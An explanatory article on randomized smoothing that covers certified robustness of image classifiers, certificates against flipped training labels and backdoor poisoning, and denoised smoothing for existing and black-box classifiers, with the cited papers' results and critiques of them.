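# Certified robustness to flipped training labels and for pretrained classifiers: three extensions of randomized smoothing

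## What a smoothing certificate promises and how it is computed

Randomized smoothing is a way to make a classifier's answers provably stable. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the image can alter that answer. Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University gave the method its standard form in 2019. Over the next three years, Kolter and various collaborators extended it to attacks on training labels and to existing classifiers that had not been trained for smoothing.

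The best-known threat to a classifier is the adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. A label-flipping attack is data poisoning that changes only the training labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. Someone who reports legitimate mail as spam, and spam as legitimate, can cause the filter to let a particular message through.

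Most early defences against adversarial examples were heuristic, and their inventors published them after the known attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine such defences from a single machine-learning conference and broke six completely and one partly. Attacks usually alter an image by following the gradient, the direction in which a change to the pixels most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to the attacker, but in most cases adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker could find them by approximating the gradient. Because one working attack is enough to defeat a defence, the defender has to show that no attack can work, which any number of failed attacks cannot establish.

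The techniques available in early 2019 for proving a network's robustness analyzed its internals, and none could handle networks large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs.

### From votes to a radius

The guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier it is built from. The base classifier is an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) is added independently to each pixel value.

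Suppose the base classifier returns the winning class with probability pA under the noise, and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input closer to the original than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius, measured in Euclidean (l2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

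In practice one rarely bothers with pB. The runner-up cannot have more than what the winner leaves over, so the defender puts 1 − pA in its place, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula shrinks to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the winner's vote share. This gives something away. With pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.2 the full formula yields 0.55σ and the short one only 0.25σ, and when p is below one half the short one certifies nothing at all. Cohen and colleagues accepted the loss because, in their experience, the votes that the winner fails to get tend to go to a single rival anyway.

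The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, whose decision boundaries may be far too complicated for anyone to describe. The proof therefore has to cover every classifier with vote share p, and it does so by finding the worst one. Picture the noisy copies as a round cloud of points centred on the image. An attack moves the centre, and the cloud moves with it. Now imagine a malicious designer who must award the winning class to a share p of the old cloud, but who would like that region to hold as little as possible of the new one. The designer should pick points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of new density to old depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the attack, and it grows steadily in that direction. So the best the designer can do is to take everything on the near side of a plane at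 right angles to the attack. The worst case is a flat boundary. (Statisticians will recognise the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

If the boundary is a plane and a share p of the noise cloud around the original image lies on the image's side, the plane is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. An attack of length d straight toward the plane cuts the winning class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the plane. The certified radius is therefore the distance to the plane. Any other base classifier with the same vote share also keeps its majority under every attack shorter than this radius, whatever the shape of its boundary.

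Earlier papers by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, who introduced the technique as a provable defence, and by Bai Li and colleagues proved guarantees of the same kind with smaller radii. The 2019 formula gives the largest radius, R, that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly the same vote shares has a smoothed version that changes its answer. A larger certificate requires either more knowledge of the base classifier or a higher vote share.

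### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling, using the following procedure from Cohen and colleagues.

1. Fix the noise level σ, the same for all inputs.
2. Classify a small number of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) and note the most frequent class. This is only a guess at the winner.
3. Classify a large fresh batch of n noisy copies (100,000) and count the votes for that class.
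4. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. The chance that the true p lies below the bound is at most the failure probability, which they set at 0.001.
5. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses a fresh batch because a class that came first in a sample may have done so partly by luck, and reusing the same votes would then overstate its share.

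If σ = 0.25 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the observed share is 0.99. The Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a proportion, gives p ≥ 0.9865 at a failure probability of 0.001. Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.21, or about 0.55. Using the raw share of 0.99 would have given 0.58. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the radius drops to about 0.31. With 5,100, the top answer still has a majority, but the lower bound is just below one half, so the procedure abstains.

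Sampling also limits the radius. If the true share is p, all n copies get the same answer with probability pⁿ. When this happens, the defender can exclude only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001. This gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n), which approaches 1 very slowly as n grows. At σ = 0.25, the largest possible certified radius is 0.38 for n = 100, 0.80 for n = 10,000 and 0.95 for n = 100,000. A million samples would raise it only to about 1.09. These limits apply however good the base classifier is. Even a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would be certified only to a radius of 0.95 with 100,000 samples, although no perturbation could change its answer.

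Sampling makes certification slow. Cohen and colleagues (2019) took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 images of the usual test set would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy, with abstentions on 12% of images. Park and colleagues speed up certification by training a second network to predict the vote share in one pass, and they come within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy that sampling achieves. But their error rate holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as a calibration set, whereas Cohen and colleagues' procedure bounds the probability of failure at each input separately, wherever the input came from.

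### What the certificate leaves open

A certified prediction can still be wrong. If the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a husky photo as a wolf, the smoothed classifier will also predict a wolf and certify a large radius. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies at a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right when there is no attack.

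The certificate also does not cover the base classifier, which an attacker with direct access can fool as easily as before. If a company certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier, perhaps to avoid running 100 passes per image, the certificate does not apply to the deployed system.

The theorem guarantees nothing beyond the radius R, but an attack does not necessarily exist there. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples for 17% of certified images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. This suggests that the true safe distance is often larger than R, though failed attacks are weak evidence for the reasons already given. Even within R, the guarantee applies to the ideal majority over infinitely many copies, while the procedure uses a finite sample. An attacker who stays just within R can bring the vote so close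 to even that the procedure has to abstain, though it never gives a wrong answer.

### Accuracy, and the need for training under noise

The main result Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 was a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. This means that for about half the test images, no change of Euclidean length below 0.5 could have produced a wrong answer. The figure comes from 500 test images, so its sampling error is about four points either way. The base classifier was ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and they trained a separate copy for each noise level.

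| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50. A summary table early in the paper attributes the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.50, which is impossible under that ceiling. The appendix gives the correct σ. More noise allows larger radii, because R is proportional to σ, but it also destroys detail that the classifier needs, and clean accuracy falls from 67% to 44%.

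This tradeoff is somewhat less severe for high-resolution images. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling an image's width and height can allow twice the σ, and therefore twice the certified radius, at the same vote share.

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet, but it no longer is. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network of two billion parameters whose output provably cannot change faster than its input. They certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41%. Smoothing had certified 37% with a clean accuracy of 57% seven years earlier, but LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic, so it needs no sampling and has no failure probability.

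The main drawback of smoothing is that it needs a base classifier that can handle heavy noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is useful only if the classifier consistently predicts the same class for noisy copies of an input. Ordinary classifiers are unreliable on such copies because they are trained on clean images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 pixel values, so noise at σ = 0.25 moves it a Euclidean distance of roughly 97, nearly two hundred times the radius of 0.5 that the defender hopes to certify. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) smoothed an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 and measured a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 12%.

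To address this, Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier from the start on images with noise of the same level σ added. Training at a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much. So each noise level needs its own training run, and the owner of an existing classifier has to replace it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still lists this dependence on noise training and the 10,000 to 100,000 passes per input as the two practical obstacles to smoothing. Its method avoids both by replacing the noisy passes with a linear approximation to most of the network, so the resulting radius is only as trustworthy as the approximation.

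Three later papers, all co-authored by Kolter, extend the 2019 method. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) moved the noise from the input to the training labels, so the certificate gives the number of labels an attacker could flip without changing a given prediction. Salman and colleagues (2020) left the existing classifier unchanged and put a specially trained denoiser in front of it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is a type of image generator that learns by removing noise.

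## Certifying predictions against flipped training labels

Randomized smoothing works for any function that turns an input into an answer, so the noise doesn't have to be added to an image. Rosenfeld and colleagues apply it to a function that takes in a whole training set, trains a model on it and predicts the class of one test example. The smoothed prediction is the majority answer one would get by repeatedly flipping each training label with probability q, training a model on the result and predicting the test example. If nearly all of the models would give the same answer, a small number of deliberate flips cannot change the majority.

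### The attacker and the guarantee

The attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training set. He can change any r training labels, but not the inputs, and can choose a different set of labels for each test example. Earlier guarantees against poisoning mostly concerned average accuracy over the test set, usually under assumptions about the data. An attacker could stay within such a guarantee and still get a particular email past a spam filter. A pointwise certificate gives, for each prediction, a number of label flips that are guaranteed not to change it. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that this suits decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole.

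The guarantee also applies when the training labels have already been altered, which matters because the defender rarely has clean ones. Suppose a prediction is certified against 20 flips and someone has already flipped 15 labels. The clean labels differ from the altered ones in only 15 places, which is within the certified 20, so training on the clean labels would have produced the same prediction.

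Certified accuracy is pessimistic here. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, point out that a developer usually trains a model once, so a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all the test examples. Accuracy under such an attack is at least the certified accuracy and may be much higher.

### From a vote share to a number of flips

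When two sets of training labels differ in r places and each label is flipped independently with probability q, the certificate depends on how different the two resulting distributions are. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Because the flips are independent, the divergence is the sum of each label's contribution, which is (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) where the two sets differ and zero where they agree. The total is therefore r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).

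Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown how much divergence it takes to overturn a majority. Bringing the winner's share down from p to one half requires at least −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The prediction is therefore safe as long as

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.4, the denominator is 0.162. A vote share of 0.99 then certifies 19 flips, and 0.999 certifies 34. Certifying 100 flips requires a share of about 0.99999998. Sampling could not establish a share that high, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 models would certify only 50 flips. At q = 0.0001, a value that turns out to be useful, the same vote would not certify even one flip.

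The formula is simple, but a combinatorial calculation, adapted from work by Guang-He Lee and colleagues on discrete inputs, gives a tighter bound by finding the true worst case for a given vote share. It certifies about twice as many flips as the formula in the comparison Rosenfeld and colleagues plot at q = 0.4, but it requires a lot of computation beforehand.

### Why no sampling is needed

Training thousands of networks for each certificate would be impractical. The solution is to choose a training method simple enough that we can bound the vote share analytically.

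1. Turn every input into a list of features without using the suspect labels. The features can come from a network trained on a related task, or from a method that learns from unlabeled data.
2. Fit the labels, coded as 0 and 1, to the features by regularized least squares, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
3. For each test example, compute the weight αᵢ that each training label carries in its prediction. If X holds the training features, h the features of the test example and λ the strength of the penalty, the weights are α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h. The model predicts class 1 if the weighted sum of the labels is at least ½, and class 0 otherwise.
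4. Bound the probability that random flips push this sum across ½.
5. Put the resulting lower bound on p into the formula above and round down.

The third step makes the method practical because the weights depend on the inputs but not the labels, so flipping labels never requires a new fit.

The fourth step uses a Chernoff bound. If the model predicts class 1, a vote can be wrong only when S, the weighted sum after the random flips, is ½ or less. In that case e^(t(½ − S)) is at least 1 for any positive t, so its average over the random flips is at least the probability of a wrong vote. Because the flips are independent, this average is a product with one factor per training label, and each factor has two terms, one for a flipped label and one for an unflipped label. A standard numerical method then finds the t that gives the smallest bound. The bound requires no sampling, so it has no failure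 probability, and the work per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training labels. With more than two classes, the procedure compares classes in pairs, and a flipped label moves to one of the other classes at random.

Suppose 1,000 training labels are all class 1 and carry equal weight, so an attacker must flip about 500 of them to change the prediction. At q = 0.4, the Chernoff bound shows that fewer than 1.4 in a billion votes are wrong, and the formula certifies 117 flips. It certifies 179 at q = 0.01 and 212 at q = 0.0001. These numbers are well below 500 mainly because the formula has to hold for every training procedure with the same vote share, including ones far more fragile than a weighted sum.

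### Results on images and film reviews

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In the table below, q is whichever of their settings certified the most test examples at 100 flips.

| Task | Training labels | Source of the features | q | Certified at 1 flip | Certified at 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | Network trained on the other eight digits | 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% |
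| Full MNIST (ten digits) | 60,000 | 30 statistical components of the images | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 50,000 | SimCLR, which learns from unlabeled images | 0.012 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish from ImageNet) | 1,800 | ResNet-50 trained without dogs or fish | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 51.7% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 25,000 | Averaged word vectors | 0.01 | 62.8% | 53.9% |

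On Dogfish, the undefended model was a pretrained network with only its top layer trained on the task. Using estimates of each training label's influence, the attack changed more than 99% of this model's predictions with at most 23 label flips per test image. The smoothed classifier's predictions were both correct and certified against at least 23 flips for 81.3% of test images.

This robustness comes from the regularized linear model rather than the noise, and smoothing makes it possible to prove. At q = 0.0001, random flipping leaves all 1,800 labels unchanged 84% of the time, so the smoothed classifier is almost the same as the plain regularized model. The penalty in the regression seems to matter a great deal. On MNIST 1/7, dropping it raised ordinary accuracy to almost 100% but substantially reduced the number of certified flips. The comparison with the undefended Dogfish model is looser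 still because that model used a different network for its features.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified half of the test images at 175 flips, and its certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the level of random guessing, up to 427 flips. The paper's main text gives q = 0.12 for this result, but the appendix gives q = 0.012. The appendix must be right, since at q = 0.1 certified accuracy is only 54% at 100 flips and 30% at 200.

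The IMDB figures deserve little weight. Every percentage reported for q = 0.01 is a whole multiple of 1/102, so they probably come from 102 reviews rather than the 25,000 in the test set, which would give a sampling error of about five percentage points. The small sample may also explain why certified accuracy at a single flip is 63% when the paper reports clean accuracy of 79%.

### Choosing the flip probability

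More label noise makes each flip easier to certify against. On a two-class task, a flipped label contributes 0.34 to the divergence at q = 0.3 but only 0.005 at q = 0.475. However, more noise also shrinks the majority and, if it is heavy, makes predictions worse. Both effects appear on MNIST 1/7.

| Certified accuracy on MNIST 1/7 | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
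| q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| q = 0.4 | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| q = 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |
| Undefended model, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |

In this experiment, a defender who expects few flips gains nothing measurable from smoothing. At 100 flips, the undefended model was still 91.6% accurate under the tested attack, while the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 89.2%. By 500 flips, the undefended model's accuracy was well below the certified accuracy. The undefended figures are upper bounds, since a stronger attack would lower them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own attacks "quite rudimentary". They also attacked the smoothed classifier by flipping the labels with the largest weights, and its accuracy stayed less than ten percentage points above the certified lower bound.

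On the harder tasks, heavy noise made the predictions little better than guesses, and much smaller values of q worked better. Reducing q further hardly affected ordinary accuracy but kept increasing the number of certified flips, as in the hypothetical example above. Numerical precision eventually limits how small q can be. At q = 0.0001, certifying 23 flips requires the share of wrong votes to be below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, and certifying 100 flips requires it to be below about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Even with a high-precision arithmetic library, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that values of q below 0.0001 required too much computation.

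### What the method has to trust

The certificate requires the final classifier to be linear in its features and the training inputs to be unaltered. It does not seem to cover clean-label attacks, which alter training images but leave their labels alone. The weights α are computed from the training inputs, so altering an image changes the weights, which the certificate treats as fixed. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the certificate does cover these attacks, arguing that altering an image until it no longer matches its label is as bad as flipping the label.

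The choice of λ leaves a smaller gap. Strictly, the certificate holds only for a λ chosen without the suspect labels, but the formula used in the experiments includes an estimate of the noise in the data, computed from the training labels. Flipping labels would therefore shift λ a little, and the weights with it.

### Splitting the labels among many models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, dropped the noise altogether. They sort the training images in a way that ignores the labels, deal them out into k groups, and train one model on the labels of each group. All the models may use features learned from the full set of unlabeled images. The models then vote. One flipped label lies in one group, so it can change at most one vote, and moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate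 is

r = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down,

with one vote taken off the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. With 900 votes against 60, for instance, no set of 420 flips can change the answer. The models can be deep networks, and the guarantee is deterministic as long as the training is, which Levine and Feizi ensured by fixing the order of the data and the random seeds.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 groups, this method certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, more than double the 175 of Rosenfeld and colleagues, who also used SimCLR features. Each model trained on only 50 labels and had 76% accuracy, but the vote reached 89%. On full MNIST, 3,000 groups certified half of the images against 645 flips. The method can never certify more than k/2 flips, where k is the number of groups, so a defender who wants to certify more has to train more models on fewer labels each.

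Levine and Feizi also showed that labels matter little in the MNIST 1/7 benchmark, which makes it a poor test of defences against flipped labels. They sorted the images into two clusters without any labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which digit. This method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified each of those predictions against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the training set.

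Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tested it on Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with seven classes. With 281 groups, each model had four labels on average, too few to cover every class. Even with 80 groups, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% without splitting. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding each model's confident predictions to its training labels.

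### Exact counts for very wide networks

Both smoothing and splitting treat the trained models as black boxes, so a low certificate may reflect either a fragile model or a loose bound. An exact certificate gives the true number of flips that a prediction can withstand. Sabanayagam and colleagues derived the first one for neural networks. They used a known result that a network of infinite width, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine, whose training problem is simple enough to write out in full. Finding the worst set of flips then becomes an integer optimization problem, which is practical to solve for only a few hundred labels.

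Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They chose training settings under which the prediction is again a sum of labels with fixed weights. The best attack is then to flip the labels that most support the current prediction, in order, until the prediction changes. The number of flips this takes is the exact minimum. In the made-up case above, this would give the true figure of about 500 instead of 212.

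They then applied the idea to voting. Levine and Feizi had to assume that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model takes and look for the smallest total that would overturn the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, with strongly regularized models, the median certificate was 219 flips with 10 groups, about 26.5% more than the 173 with 1,000 groups. With weak regularization, using more groups increased the median. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they are not comparable with the 392 above.

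A single model certified some CIFAR-10 images at up to 1,000 flips, twice the most that a vote of 1,000 models can certify. This casts doubt on the need for very large ensembles. But the certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. The CIFAR-10 network also had no nonlinear activation on top of its SimCLR features, so it was in effect a linear classifier, much like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used six years earlier.

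### Altered images and backdoors

An attacker who can alter training images as well as labels can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that the model learns to associate with a class and that the attacker later adds to a test image. Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed smoothing over the training inputs as a defence but did not develop the idea. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, give a general procedure. They train each model on a small random sample of the training set, with noise added to the images and optionally to the labels, and add noise to the test image too. Most of the poisoned examples never enter a given sample, and the noise obscures those that do. As in the label-flipping method, the certificate comes from bounding how far the attack can shift the distribution of noisy data, but this bound covers changes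 to labels, training images and the test image together.

On MNIST 1/7, they certified over 45% of test images against an attacker who alters the test image and 2% of the training images, each by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. An earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images were altered. The advantage depends on the changes being small. On full MNIST, once the attacker could move each training image by a distance of 2, the certificate was hardly better than one that allows unlimited changes.

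Label noise helped only on the two-class tasks. With ten classes, sampling alone did better. Rose and Oprea's explanation is that an image keeps most of its information when noise is added to its pixels, whereas a training example loses its only label when noise changes it. Their method also requires training many models, which the linear classifier had avoided. They trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and their certificates again have a failure probability of 0.001.

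## Certifying an existing classifier by training a denoiser

Training on noisy images doesn't help with an existing classifier that can't be changed. A company that sells image classification over the internet may not want to maintain and validate a second, noise-trained model, and its customers cannot retrain the model. Salman and colleagues designed denoised smoothing for both situations. They leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser is a neural network that takes in a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. The company has white-box access, so it can compute gradients through the classifier while training the denoiser. Its customers have black-box access and can only send images and read the answers.

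### Why the guarantee survives

Each noisy copy of the image goes through the denoiser before it reaches the classifier. The rest of the procedure, including the formula for the radius, stays the same because the theorem holds for any base classifier, and the denoiser and original classifier together form one. For the same reason, the guarantee still holds whatever other processing follows the noise, such as resizing or compression by the company's server.

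A bad denoiser cannot make a certificate false, but it can lower the vote share or make the votes agree on the wrong class.

Many earlier defences also cleaned the input before classifying it. Some cropped and rescaled the image or reduced its colour depth, and others trained a network to restore it. These defences tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks broke them. In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chose. It doesn't have to remove the attacker's perturbation, because the theorem already limits how many votes that perturbation can change. Lecuyer and colleagues also put denoisers in front of a network in their earlier work on smoothing, but they then fine-tuned the network as well, which Salman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

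### What to train the denoiser for

Each noise level needs its own denoiser. The usual way to train one is to minimize the mean squared error (MSE) between its output and the clean image,

L_MSE = E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖²,

where D is the denoiser, x a training image, δ the Gaussian noise and E the average over both. This requires neither labels nor a classifier, so a single denoiser can serve many classifiers. But it treats all pixel errors alike, whether or not they affect the classification. Salman and colleagues therefore also tried what they call the stability objective,

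L_Stab = E ℓ(F(D(x + δ)), f(x)).

Here f(x) is the class the existing classifier assigns to the clean image, F returns the same classifier's probabilities for all classes, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability F assigns to f(x). The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives f(x) a 90% probability on the denoised copy, and 2.3 if it gives f(x) a 10% probability. Training changes only the denoiser and needs no human labels. Using the true labels instead of f(x) gave much the same results.

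On CIFAR-10, training for stability from the start gave the best certificates but took 9.8 hours on one graphics card for the smallest denoiser, compared with 0.8 hours for MSE. Training for MSE first and then fine-tuning for stability was faster, since the fine-tuning added only 0.3 hours. On ImageNet, with four V100 cards, MSE training took about 9 hours and the stability stage another 36 to 42, depending on the classifier. Stability training from the start took 600 passes through the CIFAR-10 data. At the speed measured for ResNet-50, 600 passes through ImageNet would have taken more than seven weeks, so the ImageNet experiments used only the two faster methods.

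The denoisers that certify best do not produce the best-looking images. After stability training, a denoised image of an elephant has strange artifacts that the MSE version lacks. This makes sense because the stability objective does not compare the output with the original image. Any pattern of pixels that leads the classifier to the right class satisfies the objective, and the certificate depends only on the classifier's votes.

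### Surrogates for a hidden classifier

The stability objective requires gradients through the classifier, which a customer with black-box access does not have. Salman and colleagues instead train the denoiser on surrogate classifiers whose parameters are known, and hope that it will also work with the customer's classifier.

The number of surrogates needed depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained for stability from the start needed 14 surrogates to work well with an unseen ResNet-110, especially at high noise. With MSE training first, one surrogate did about as well as 14. A plausible reason is that a denoiser trained from scratch against one classifier can overfit to that classifier's quirks, and this is less likely if the denoiser already produces natural images. On ImageNet, one surrogate was enough, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 worked about equally well as surrogates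 for ResNet-50. But both are smaller versions of the same design, trained on the same images, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work on an unfamiliar classifier.

### Results

The table gives certified accuracy at four radii. Each entry is the best result over several noise levels and training settings, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
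|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 alone | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet: with denoiser, black-box | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| ImageNet: with denoiser, white-box | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| ImageNet: trained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 alone | 7% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10: with denoiser, black-box | 45% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10: with denoiser, white-box | 56% | 41% | 19% | 13% |
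| CIFAR-10: trained on noisy images | 59% | 45% | 21% | 13% |

(The 52% for a noise-trained ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 is consistent with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported, given the sampling error.)

On ImageNet, the denoiser raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33% with access to the classifier's gradients (white-box) and to 31% without it (black-box). White-box denoising still trails noise training by 19 points at that radius and by 25 at radius 1. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, white-box denoising comes within four points of noise training at every radius, but black-box denoising is far behind at 0.5. CIFAR-10's smaller size made stability training possible from the start, which may explain part of the difference. Salman and colleagues did not claim to have used the best denoisers available, and they expected better ones to improve the results.

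The black-box results for CIFAR-10 at the larger radii are worth very little, since a classifier that always predicted the same class would also reach 10% accuracy.

### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on image-labeling services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, whose models are secret. Each service returns a ranked list of labels, and they took the first as its answer. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs at σ = 0.25 and denoised the copies before sending them. On all four services, both the MSE denoiser and the denoisers fine-tuned on ResNet surrogates certified more images than smoothing without a denoiser. The fine-tuned ones usually did best, although their training hadn't used any of the services.

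The radii have to be small, because 100 votes at this noise level can certify a radius of at most 0.38. A thousand votes would raise that limit to 0.62, and using a thousand did increase certified accuracy on Azure. But the customer pays for each request, and certifying 100 images with 100 copies each already takes at least 10,000 requests per service. With only 100 images, the resulting percentages can be off by up to ten points.

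The certificate covers the whole pipeline of noise, denoiser, service and vote, not the service alone. It holds only as long as the company keeps the same model, because an update changes the base classifier whose votes established the radius. A customer has no way to verify that the model has stayed the same.

### Training by queries alone

Choosing a surrogate requires some idea of what the hidden classifier does and how. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that this may be hard for systems such as a specialized medical classifier. Their method trains the denoiser by querying the classifier itself. It changes the classifier's input slightly and estimates the gradient from the resulting change in loss.

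A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a full gradient estimate takes about one query per value. With only 192 random directions, the gradients were so inaccurate that certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 19%, compared with 52% for white-box denoised smoothing in the same experiment. To reduce the number of directions, Zhang and colleagues put an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its first half compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers, and its second half turns these back into an image. The method treats the second half as part of the hidden classifier, so 192 queries are enough to measure the effect of every number.

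This raised certified accuracy to 55%, above the white-box result. The improvement over that result came from the autoencoder, since white-box training with the same autoencoder reached 59%, about four points higher than training without gradients. The method did worse on STL-10, whose images have nine times as many pixels. Certified accuracy there was 36% at radius 0.25, and clean accuracy was 46%, compared with 77% for the undefended classifier.

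Query-based training requires too many queries to be practical for a paying customer. At 192 queries per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes almost 10 million queries, and the full schedule of 600 passes takes nearly 6 billion. Surrogate training doesn't query the hidden classifier. Query-based training is more realistic for an organization that runs the classifier on its own machines and only wants to keep its parameters private.

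### Denoising text

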